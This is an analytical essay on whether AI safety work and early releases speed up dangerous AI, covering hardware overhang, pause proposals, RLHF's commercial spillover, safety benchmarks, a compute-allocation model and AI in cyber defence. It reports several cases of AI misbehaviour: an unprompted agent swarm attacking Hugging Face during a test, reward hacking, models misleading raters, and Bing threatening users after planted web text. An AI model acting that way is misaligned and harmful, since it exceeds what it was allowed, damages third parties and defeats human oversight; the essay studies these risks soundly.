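Häggström had worked on projects aimed at general AI while believing that slower progress would usually be safer. He defended this by saying that very few AI researchers cared about controlling a superintelligence, and that he could raise the proportion by joining them and persuading others, though he admitted that he might be deluding himself. He could also have used Drexler's argument as a defence, but he did not.

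The obvious reply to the candour objection is that ignoring reactions is also a choice. A government that builds a missile shield without asking how its rivals will respond will still face their response. But taking reactions into account doesn't require anyone to hide their reasons. Häggström, for example, published his defence even though it also depended on influencing other people.

One way to separate the two is to ask whether a policy would still work if everyone knew the reason for it. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 27* suggested speeding up robotics because visible progress in robots would make the public take AI risk more seriously, although robots were "probably pretty tangential" to it. That plan fails the test because it depends on the public not knowing that robots are a side issue. Drexler's argument does better because the research it recommends is dangerous.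 But legislators who learned that a laboratory was building something dangerous partly to alarm them might conclude that the alarm was staged.

### Building AI while chips are scarce

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that already exists when somebody works out how to use it for powerful AI. If the stock is large, the new AI can run in many copies or improve very quickly, and society has little time to react. Some people conclude that building AI sooner, while chips are scarce, is safer because progress would be gradual.

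The worry is older than the companies that now use it, since Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg discussed it in 2010 and Bostrom did in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought that plentiful hardware would make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could obtain, and would help small projects that might care less about safety. These were among his reasons for thinking faster chip progress undesirable, which is different from concluding that AI should come sooner.

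OpenAI drew the second conclusion. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that building advanced AI sooner would leave less of an overhang and so seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, a gradual rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expected a slow takeoff to give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment. Like Drexler, he recommended starting something dangerous early to gain time later.

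The overhang argument assumes that chips will get cheaper and more plentiful regardless of how AI develops. The boom that followed ChatGPT does not fit this assumption well. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, sold about $15 billion of data-centre products in the financial year that ended in January 2023, and about $115 billion two years later. Most of the increase came from demand for AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres. These efforts to end the scarcity of chips are hard to reconcile with the argument that scarcity makes it safe to build AI now.

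Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that without an early push, the stock of suitable chips grows by 40% a year and powerful AI arrives after 12 years. The stock is then 1.4^12, or about 57 times its starting size. Now suppose an early push brings AI forward to year 6. If the stock still grows by 40% a year, it reaches only 7.5 times its starting size, as Altman's argument implies. But if the push raises growth to 120% a year, the stock reaches 2.2^6, or about 113 times its starting size, so AI arrives sooner and with twice as many chips. The early push results in fewer chips when AI arrives only if their growth stays below 96% a year.

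OpenAI's argument was partly right, though. An overhang consists of unused chips, and AI companies have bought nearly all the advanced chips they could get. The public has been able to watch AI improve from one model to the next, which might not have happened if someone had discovered the method in 2035 with all the chips already in place. But a company can quickly move chips from answering customers' questions to AI research, so if AI systems learn to do that research themselves, the data centres built for chatbots would become another kind of overhang.

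### How a pause could backfire

In Drexler's argument, something that looks harmful does good because of how people react. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the reverse case, a pause in AI development that looks protective but does harm.

Most of his paper is about whether waiting would be worthwhile if someone could choose when to launch superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Suppose that launching kills everyone with probability x, but otherwise raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching is better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

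A delay is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk enough to outweigh the deaths that occur during the delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. He also expects research to progress fastest once the finished system exists and people can test it. He therefore advises moving quickly until the AI is ready and then being prepared to pause before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Like Drexler, he expects preparation to go better once the dangerous technology is close.

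However, nobody can simply choose the date, and Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several could make people less willing to act later. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If a campaign fails and no catastrophe follows, its supporters lose credibility. AI companies may also unite in their own defense and push safety researchers aside.

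A pause in AI development could also drive developers to less cautious countries or into secrecy, and an exemption for national security could shift AI toward military uses. Bostrom also lists the risk of an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be explosive when it ends, and people will not have had the chance to get used to weaker systems. This objection is much weaker against a pause that covers chips and algorithms too, but such a pause would need more enforcement. Bostrom fears that the enforcement could outlast its purpose and lead to a permanent ban or a more totalitarian world.

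Bostrom's list of dangers is useful for designing a pause, but it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good, because he gives no probabilities and the dangers don't all apply to the same pause. For example, a pause that companies can easily escape by moving abroad is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. He also mentions benefits, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that the current lead is only a few months.

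In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström strongly criticises Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and doesn't address whether people consent to the risk, and he dreads policymakers reading the paper. When Bostrom posted it on a forum, he acknowledged that his planned analysis of existential risk "might never get done". Häggström's complaint is partly about how others will react to what Bostrom chose to publish first. He isn't asking Bostrom to hide his views, so he is consistent with what he wrote in 2014, but his complaint shows how hard it is to judge what to say without being influenced by how others might react.

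### What followed ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the closest thing to a test of Drexler's argument. OpenAI had trained the chatbot partly on people's ratings of its answers. The company had commercial reasons for releasing its products, but Altman also argued in 2023 that society needed to be introduced to AI gradually to adapt.

Attention came quickly after ChatGPT's release. UBS analysts estimated that the chatbot had 100 million users within about two months. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

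Governments also acted in the autumn of 2023. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. All of this fits Drexler's prediction that a visible effort makes people prepare.

Investment also surged after the release. Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI, and Google announced a rival chatbot within weeks. Britain initially budgeted £100 million for its new AI safety team. Preparation doesn't have to cost as much as the technology itself, but this was a small fraction of Microsoft's reported investment alone.

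### What the release caused

Some of these events would have happened anyway. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so ChatGPT can't have caused it, although ChatGPT's release greatly increased legislators' interest in rules for large general-purpose models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anthropic, a rival company, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. A successful chatbot from some company was therefore probably a year or two away at most.

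Pew measured almost the same level of public concern in 2021 and late 2022, so the jump that followed is easier to attribute to ChatGPT and the products that came after it. The British institute would also very likely not have existed in 2023 without the attention ChatGPT brought.

It is harder to say whether the release of ChatGPT made powerful AI arrive sooner. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by four to five times a year since 2010. This trend did not change suddenly after the release, which may have made little difference or may have kept the trend going when it could have slowed. The cost of training was also growing, by about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in 2022 would be followed by one costing about $1.4 billion three years later, and few investors would have paid for that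 without evidence that people wanted the product.

The early effort therefore seems to have produced both preparation and a race, and nobody has measured how many years it added or removed. Drexler's third and fourth steps are necessary for preparation, but neither guarantees that it will happen or last.

### The political swing

Governments' focus on AI safety later weakened. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month.

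In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic head Dario Amodei says he thinks worry about AI peaked in 2023–2024, when some of the least sensible people got the most attention. He writes that a backlash was inevitable because they called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Häggström calls Amodei's description of these people a straw man, and asks how anyone could discuss a plan to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" without sounding like science fiction.

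If Amodei is right, this is one of the failures on Bostrom's list, in which early warnings make later ones less credible. But Trump's election had many causes that had nothing to do with AI. The investment boom probably mattered too, by making the industry more important to politicians and giving the government a reason not to slow AI down, even as the industry's success alarmed the public. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as vital to global competition and as an engine of the stock market.

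### The letter and the essay of 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic wrote in a post that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

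The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in late July, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed it. They worried that AI would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The next day, ABC13 Houston's website ran a CNN report headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the kind of distortion Bostrom had predicted.

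The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the letter's writers for asking only for preparation and not spelling out how bad the danger could be, because this careful wording let more people sign. It also made it harder to know what the signatories believed, though their personal comments, published beside the letter, partly solved that problem. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

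Some outside experts supported preparation for similar reasons. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, and feared that a backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. They recommended steps that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless, including better ways to check that rival countries keep their agreements.

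In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to. He proposed giving independent evaluators permanent access to each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these immediately.

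Amodei also wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thought that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right about experiments on AI models, but governments can also use the time a pause provides. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Institutions that slow might have benefited a lot from an earlier start.

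The heads of several rival companies supported the essay. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed that progress should slow. Others questioned Amodei's motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, should not set the pace. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

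Bostrom and Häggström warned of this distrust, although commercial interest would have caused some of it even if everyone had always been candid. A warning from someone who profits from the technology is ambiguous because it may also be an advertisement. But Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is better evidence than another statement would be, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

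### Governments up to December 2026

Trump rejected the call to slow down. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), he saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. One danger on Bostrom's list is that calls for a pause intensify competition between countries. But China and the United States were already competing hard, so these reactions are weak evidence that the essay made things worse.

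Later in September, Trump and the heads of the main American AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December, the White House had given the companies until 31 December to hire external auditors. It also describes three serious proposals in Congress, all of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

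The public wanted much more AI regulation than the law provided. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five want safety rules even if they slow development. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of those voters may have been thinking more of data centres near their homes than of losing control of AI, so their votes are not clear evidence of support for the kind of preparation Drexler had in mind.

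Even this much support may not produce a law soon. Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, but the Democrats will have 56 senators and about 259 representatives. Wiblin thinks enough Republicans could vote for narrower measures, such as stronger export controls or a requirement that companies stop foreign governments from stealing their models. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. By his estimate, the new Congress will have two to eight months to act after it meets in January 2027.

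## Human feedback: a safety method that made chatbots useful

ChatGPT attracted and alarmed so many people partly because it usually did what they asked, which models trained only to continue text often fail to do. OpenAI made it better at this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that researchers worried about AI safety had begun developing years earlier. Some people who share that worry think RLHF mainly sped up the development of the technology it was meant to make safer.

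### Why safety researchers wanted it

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but very hard for a task such as tidying a table. A simple rule often rewards something other than what its author wanted. Safety researchers saw this as a small version of a larger danger, that a powerful AI could pursue a goal slightly different from the one people intended.

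Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced a written reward rule with human judgement. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. One neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and another learned to behave in ways that the first scored highly. People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward rule.

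Paul Christiano, who led this work, thought the simplest plausible way to control advanced AI was to have people rate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people can't judge work they don't understand, and an AI might behave well only until nobody could stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought the approach would fail because so many human judgements would be too expensive, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. His plan was to show that the basic method worked, so that researchers could start on improvements, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

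### From comparisons to a chatbot

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, its language model from 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the resulting models InstructGPT. The training went as follows:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
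2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give each answer a score.
4. The language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

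The reward model turns scores into predictions about people. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the answers people preferred.

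The last step needs a restraint, because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model can find answers that exploit its errors. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story of Christiano's about an OpenAI model that earned its reward for positive sentiment. It settled on wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about one whatever the prompt. To discourage this kind of drift, Ouyang and his colleagues trained the model to maximise

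r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the imitation model from the first step, and β sets how much drift costs. An answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the imitation model loses about 3β points. They also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, so that the model would not forget other skills.

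### A small model against a large one

Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them on prompts from customers whose prompts they had not used in training. The smallest model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while the full GPT-3 had 175 billion. The contractors preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the full GPT-3 without this training, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They preferred the trained model with 175 billion parameters to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 got the examples.

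Most of the judges were people whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, which might have biased them towards it, but other contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which might also have favoured it, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

The improvement was also cheap. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 1.6% of the computation used to train GPT-3, though the contractors' wages were an additional cost. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that spending more on alignment was a better investment at the time than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. They considered this good news for safety, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that costs little and improves the product. But the result is also a clear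 example of spillover.

Safety improved less consistently than usefulness. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The contractors had prioritized helpfulness during training, and the researchers listed the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. At this stage human feedback had mostly made the model better at following instructions, so its safety depended on who was using it. Later models were also trained with human feedback to refuse some requests.

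### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on human feedback in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that human feedback was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the obvious problems. He also argued that companies would have adopted it without help from safety researchers as it became more important. He thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and done "this or something else equally good."

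He also thought little time had been lost. In a footnote added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, had sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent. That might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that if researchers had held the method back, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up more abruptly, which is a version of the overhang argument.

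He weighed this small downside against what researchers had learned. More ambitious proposals, including debate, also train a model on expensive human judgements, so they need the same techniques. Human feedback also makes it easier to produce realistic failures in the laboratory, such as a model that learns to mislead the people rating it. He thought researchers would learn more from such a failure than from an argument about what might go wrong.

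Christiano's concessions are some of the best evidence against his view. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by about a factor of 100. Most of the research meant to build on human feedback worked poorly with GPT-3 and only began to work later. He found this the most convincing argument that the early work had little benefit, since safety researchers could have worked on other things while waiting for someone else to develop the method. He also thought that any harm done by safety-minded people came more from helping to train language models at all than from human feedback.

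### The case that it sped up commercial AI

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought the method's main commercial advantage was that it let companies control what their chatbots said. Earlier chatbots, he argued, had failed largely because their makers couldn't stop them from saying offensive things, and fixing this by giving them good conversations to imitate would have taken much more work.

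Habryka also doubted that others would soon have developed the method. The only other company he knew of that had done so was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that DeepMind described in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher behind Sparrow, had led OpenAI's first project on human feedback for language models, so Sparrow is weak evidence that the idea would have arisen independently.

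Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also listed improvements to the underlying model between GPT-3 and ChatGPT that were unrelated to human feedback.

As they argued, Habryka and Christiano came closer than their opening claims suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted this. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI. He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his estimate for the method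 alone would be at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano's would be less than one to four weeks.

A difference of a month or two seems too small to decide whether a research programme was a mistake. But Habryka was at least as worried about the number of companies involved. He expected that regulating AI and proceeding cautiously would both be harder once Google and Microsoft were committed to it. This effect is hard to measure in weeks. Christiano thought it might even be good for the public to wake up to AI earlier, which is close to Drexler's argument.

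### What each side needs to be true

Another commenter pointed out that if human feedback would have come anyway, its benefits would have too, so the work was neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. He is right, but bringing the harms sooner matters too.

Christiano's defence therefore works only if safety researchers gained more from the early start than AI companies did. He argued that they did, because OpenAI's safety team developed the method before it was commercially important, so for several years only researchers had a use for it. Work done in those years could have shortened the exposure window. But if the follow-up research had to wait for larger models, as he conceded, researchers could not use much of their head start.

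The critics' argument holds only if chatbots would have stayed unattractive for a long time without the safety researchers' work. This requires that nobody else would have developed human feedback soon, and that imitation would not have produced chatbots good enough to sell. If either condition fails, the work made little difference to the race.

The evidence on imitation is suggestive at best. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. According to commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating answers that human reviewers rated highly. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. But the two models may also have had different training data, which could have affected the results. Both relied on human ratings, so the comparison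 would show the value of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback as a whole.

The InstructGPT experiments found a larger difference, with people preferring the fully trained model to an imitation-only model of the same size about 73% of the time. But *LIMA*, a 2023 study led by researchers at Meta, suggests that imitation can do better. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning, and people judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. By then the researchers had a newer underlying model, and people had already seen what a good chatbot looked like.

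Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023, is another disputed example. Habryka cited an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning, and took its behaviour as a sign of how unsellable a chatbot would be without the method. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly. Bing was also easier to provoke because it could search the web, where users could plant text for it to find.

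A better test would have been a free, easy-to-use chatbot, released before ChatGPT, with an equally good underlying model but only imitation training. The closest thing was probably BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the American public in August 2022 and which few people used for long. Its underlying model was much weaker than OpenAI's, so its failure is weak evidence about the training method. Even a perfect comparison of products would not show how much safer later systems are because researchers had this method a few years early.

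### Can anyone measure spillover?

Spillover from human feedback is hard to judge even in hindsight, so a funder would like some way to measure it for other methods. The best-known attempt to separate progress in safety from progress in capability is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the test results. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

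Scores on many safety tests closely tracked general capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict ordinary moral judgements. More capable models tended to do better on both, whether or not anyone had tried to make them safer. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were consistently more dangerous.

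Even within one topic, the relationship between safety and capability can depend on the measure used. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model gets more answers right, and it tracked capability almost perfectly. A measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy was only weakly related to capability.

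These correlations are useful for choosing benchmarks, but they don't measure spillover. They come from comparing finished models, so they can't show whether a particular piece of safety research made any model more capable. A high correlation may only mean that capability helps with the safety task.

Human feedback shows how misleading a low score could be. Before Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary text prediction to the training, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Someone who judged spillover by such tests would have concluded that human feedback had none, or even that it reduced capability. If Habryka is right, most of its spillover came from making models more attractive to customers and investors, which those tests don't measure.

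### Publishing what researchers find inside models

The same worry applies to interpretability research, which studies how a trained network produces its answers. This research could help people detect a model that is deceiving them, but understanding why a network works may also help engineers build a better one. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern it saw earlier in the text. Within a year, academics designing faster alternatives to the usual language model architecture were testing their designs for this ability.

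Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that there was no general answer to whether such research should be public. They recommended publishing most of it widely, but first showing the work most likely to advance capabilities to a small group of trusted people. This seems sensible, but it relies on researchers to recognise dangerous work in advance, which Soviet censors failed to do when they released Ufimtsev's work on radar. Secrecy also hinders safety research, because other researchers can't check or build on findings they haven't seen.

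### Committing to safety research before knowing how it works

Uncertainty about spillover also matters for deciding how much safety research to do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. In the model, a regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers can lose and how long progress can be delayed.

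In one part of the paper, the regulator must fix the shares before learning how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ, for example, in how productive the research is, whether its lessons still apply to stronger models, and whether the danger continues after AI reaches its final level. In three of them, safety research also advances capability, and each unit of computing power used for safety counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research.

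Gan judges a fixed split by its regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best split chosen with full knowledge. The regulator picks the split whose largest regret is smallest. In the main case, that split's regret is at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten possibilities without spillover, but it can reach 5.9 points with spillover. When Gan varied the model's other assumptions, the regret without spillover stayed below 1.2 points, while the regret from spillover was between 7.2 and 10.7.

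Without spillover, not knowing how well safety research works does little harm. A given split has the same effect on customers and on the pace of progress however well the research works, so the regulator knows in advance which splits are acceptable. Of those, roughly the same one is best whether safety research is strong or weak.

In the model, most of the regret from spillover comes from a missed opportunity to do more safety research. One of the chosen splits gives 50% of computing power to capability research and 14.5% to safety. With spillover, that much safety work speeds up capability research by only about 2% at any given stage, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 58.05% to 58.68%. Faster progress also gives customers better models sooner, so the policy burdens them less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this could have used that margin for more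 safety research and reduced the probability to about 53%.

This is nearly the opposite of the complaint about human feedback, in which spillover was a reason to do less of the research. Gan models only one company and represents its rivals by a deadline, so safety research in the model can't attract new competitors or start a race. If Habryka is right about ChatGPT's effects, the model leaves out the most harmful kind of spillover.

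Its inputs are also judgements rather than measurements. The 75% probability of catastrophe without extra safety research comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the starting shares, the rate at which better models speed up research, and the one-fifth spillover. A split with low regret can also still leave a high risk. In one of the possibilities where danger continues after AI stops improving, the same split leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe, as would any other split the regulator could afford.

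Still, the model gives a reason to put more effort into measuring spillover. In the case with a worst regret of 5.9 points, knowing whether spillover was present would remove all of that regret, while knowing whether safety research was weak would remove none. AI companies don't yet keep the records needed to measure spillover. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that safety research used about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. That figure doesn't show how much of the safety work also made the models more capable.

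## Giving defenders powerful AI first

Human feedback began as a safety method, and its commercial value became clear later. AI that finds flaws in software had obvious uses for both defense and attack from the start, because an engineer who finds a flaw can repair it and a criminal or spy can use it to break in. AI companies are betting that computers will become safer if defenders get the strongest models some months before everyone else. They expect attackers to have similar tools soon, so the bet depends entirely on defenders getting them first.

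### From a flaw to an installed repair

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as read other people's files. To protect users, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write and release a repair (a patch), and get people to install the patch. Finding a flaw without repairing it leaves it as dangerous as before, or slightly more so, because more people know about it.

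The slowest of these steps limits how many flaws defenders can remove. Suppose that each month AI can find 1,000 flaws, reviewers can confirm 200, programmers can patch 60 and users can install 50 patches. With a six-month head start, defenders could remove 300 flaws, even if the AI became ten times faster. If users could install 100 patches a month, defenders could remove 360 flaws, and writing patches would become the slowest step.

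Finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that people now struggle to verify, disclose and patch the flaws that AI finds. The problem is worst in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

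Organisations that own their code can move much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. With the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version. Other companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

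AI can write patches too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system, was sceptical at first but later called some of them "pretty good", according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Installing patches is harder to speed up, because a hospital or power company has to check that a patch won't break anything and then find a safe time to restart its machines.

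### What attackers gain from the same tool

Defenders have to protect a whole system, while an attacker may need only one flaw the defenders missed. Suppose a network has 50 usable flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. If defenders use AI to repair half of the flaws, it falls to 72%. But if attackers then get the same AI and it doubles their chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one rises to 93%. The defenders' gain lasts only as long as their head start, unless they use that time to repair more than half of the flaws.

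This makes attack look easier than it often is, because a well-designed system has several layers. If an attacker had to get through three independent layers like the one above, the chance of success would be 79% before the repairs and 38% after. Mythos Preview had to combine several flaws to take complete control of a Linux machine, so patching one of them might have stopped it.

Patches can also help attackers. When maintainers release one for open-source software, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Users who haven't installed the patch are then in more danger. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch to publish the details of a flaw, but the patch itself is already public.

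AI probably makes those weeks more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data, so it made another from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the broader strategy of building defences first its best-known name, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for speeding up technologies that make defence easier, provided that they don't concentrate power. His examples include air filters, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make, and secure software. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy. When it is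 hard, he expects constant conflict until the strongest party takes over as everyone's protector.

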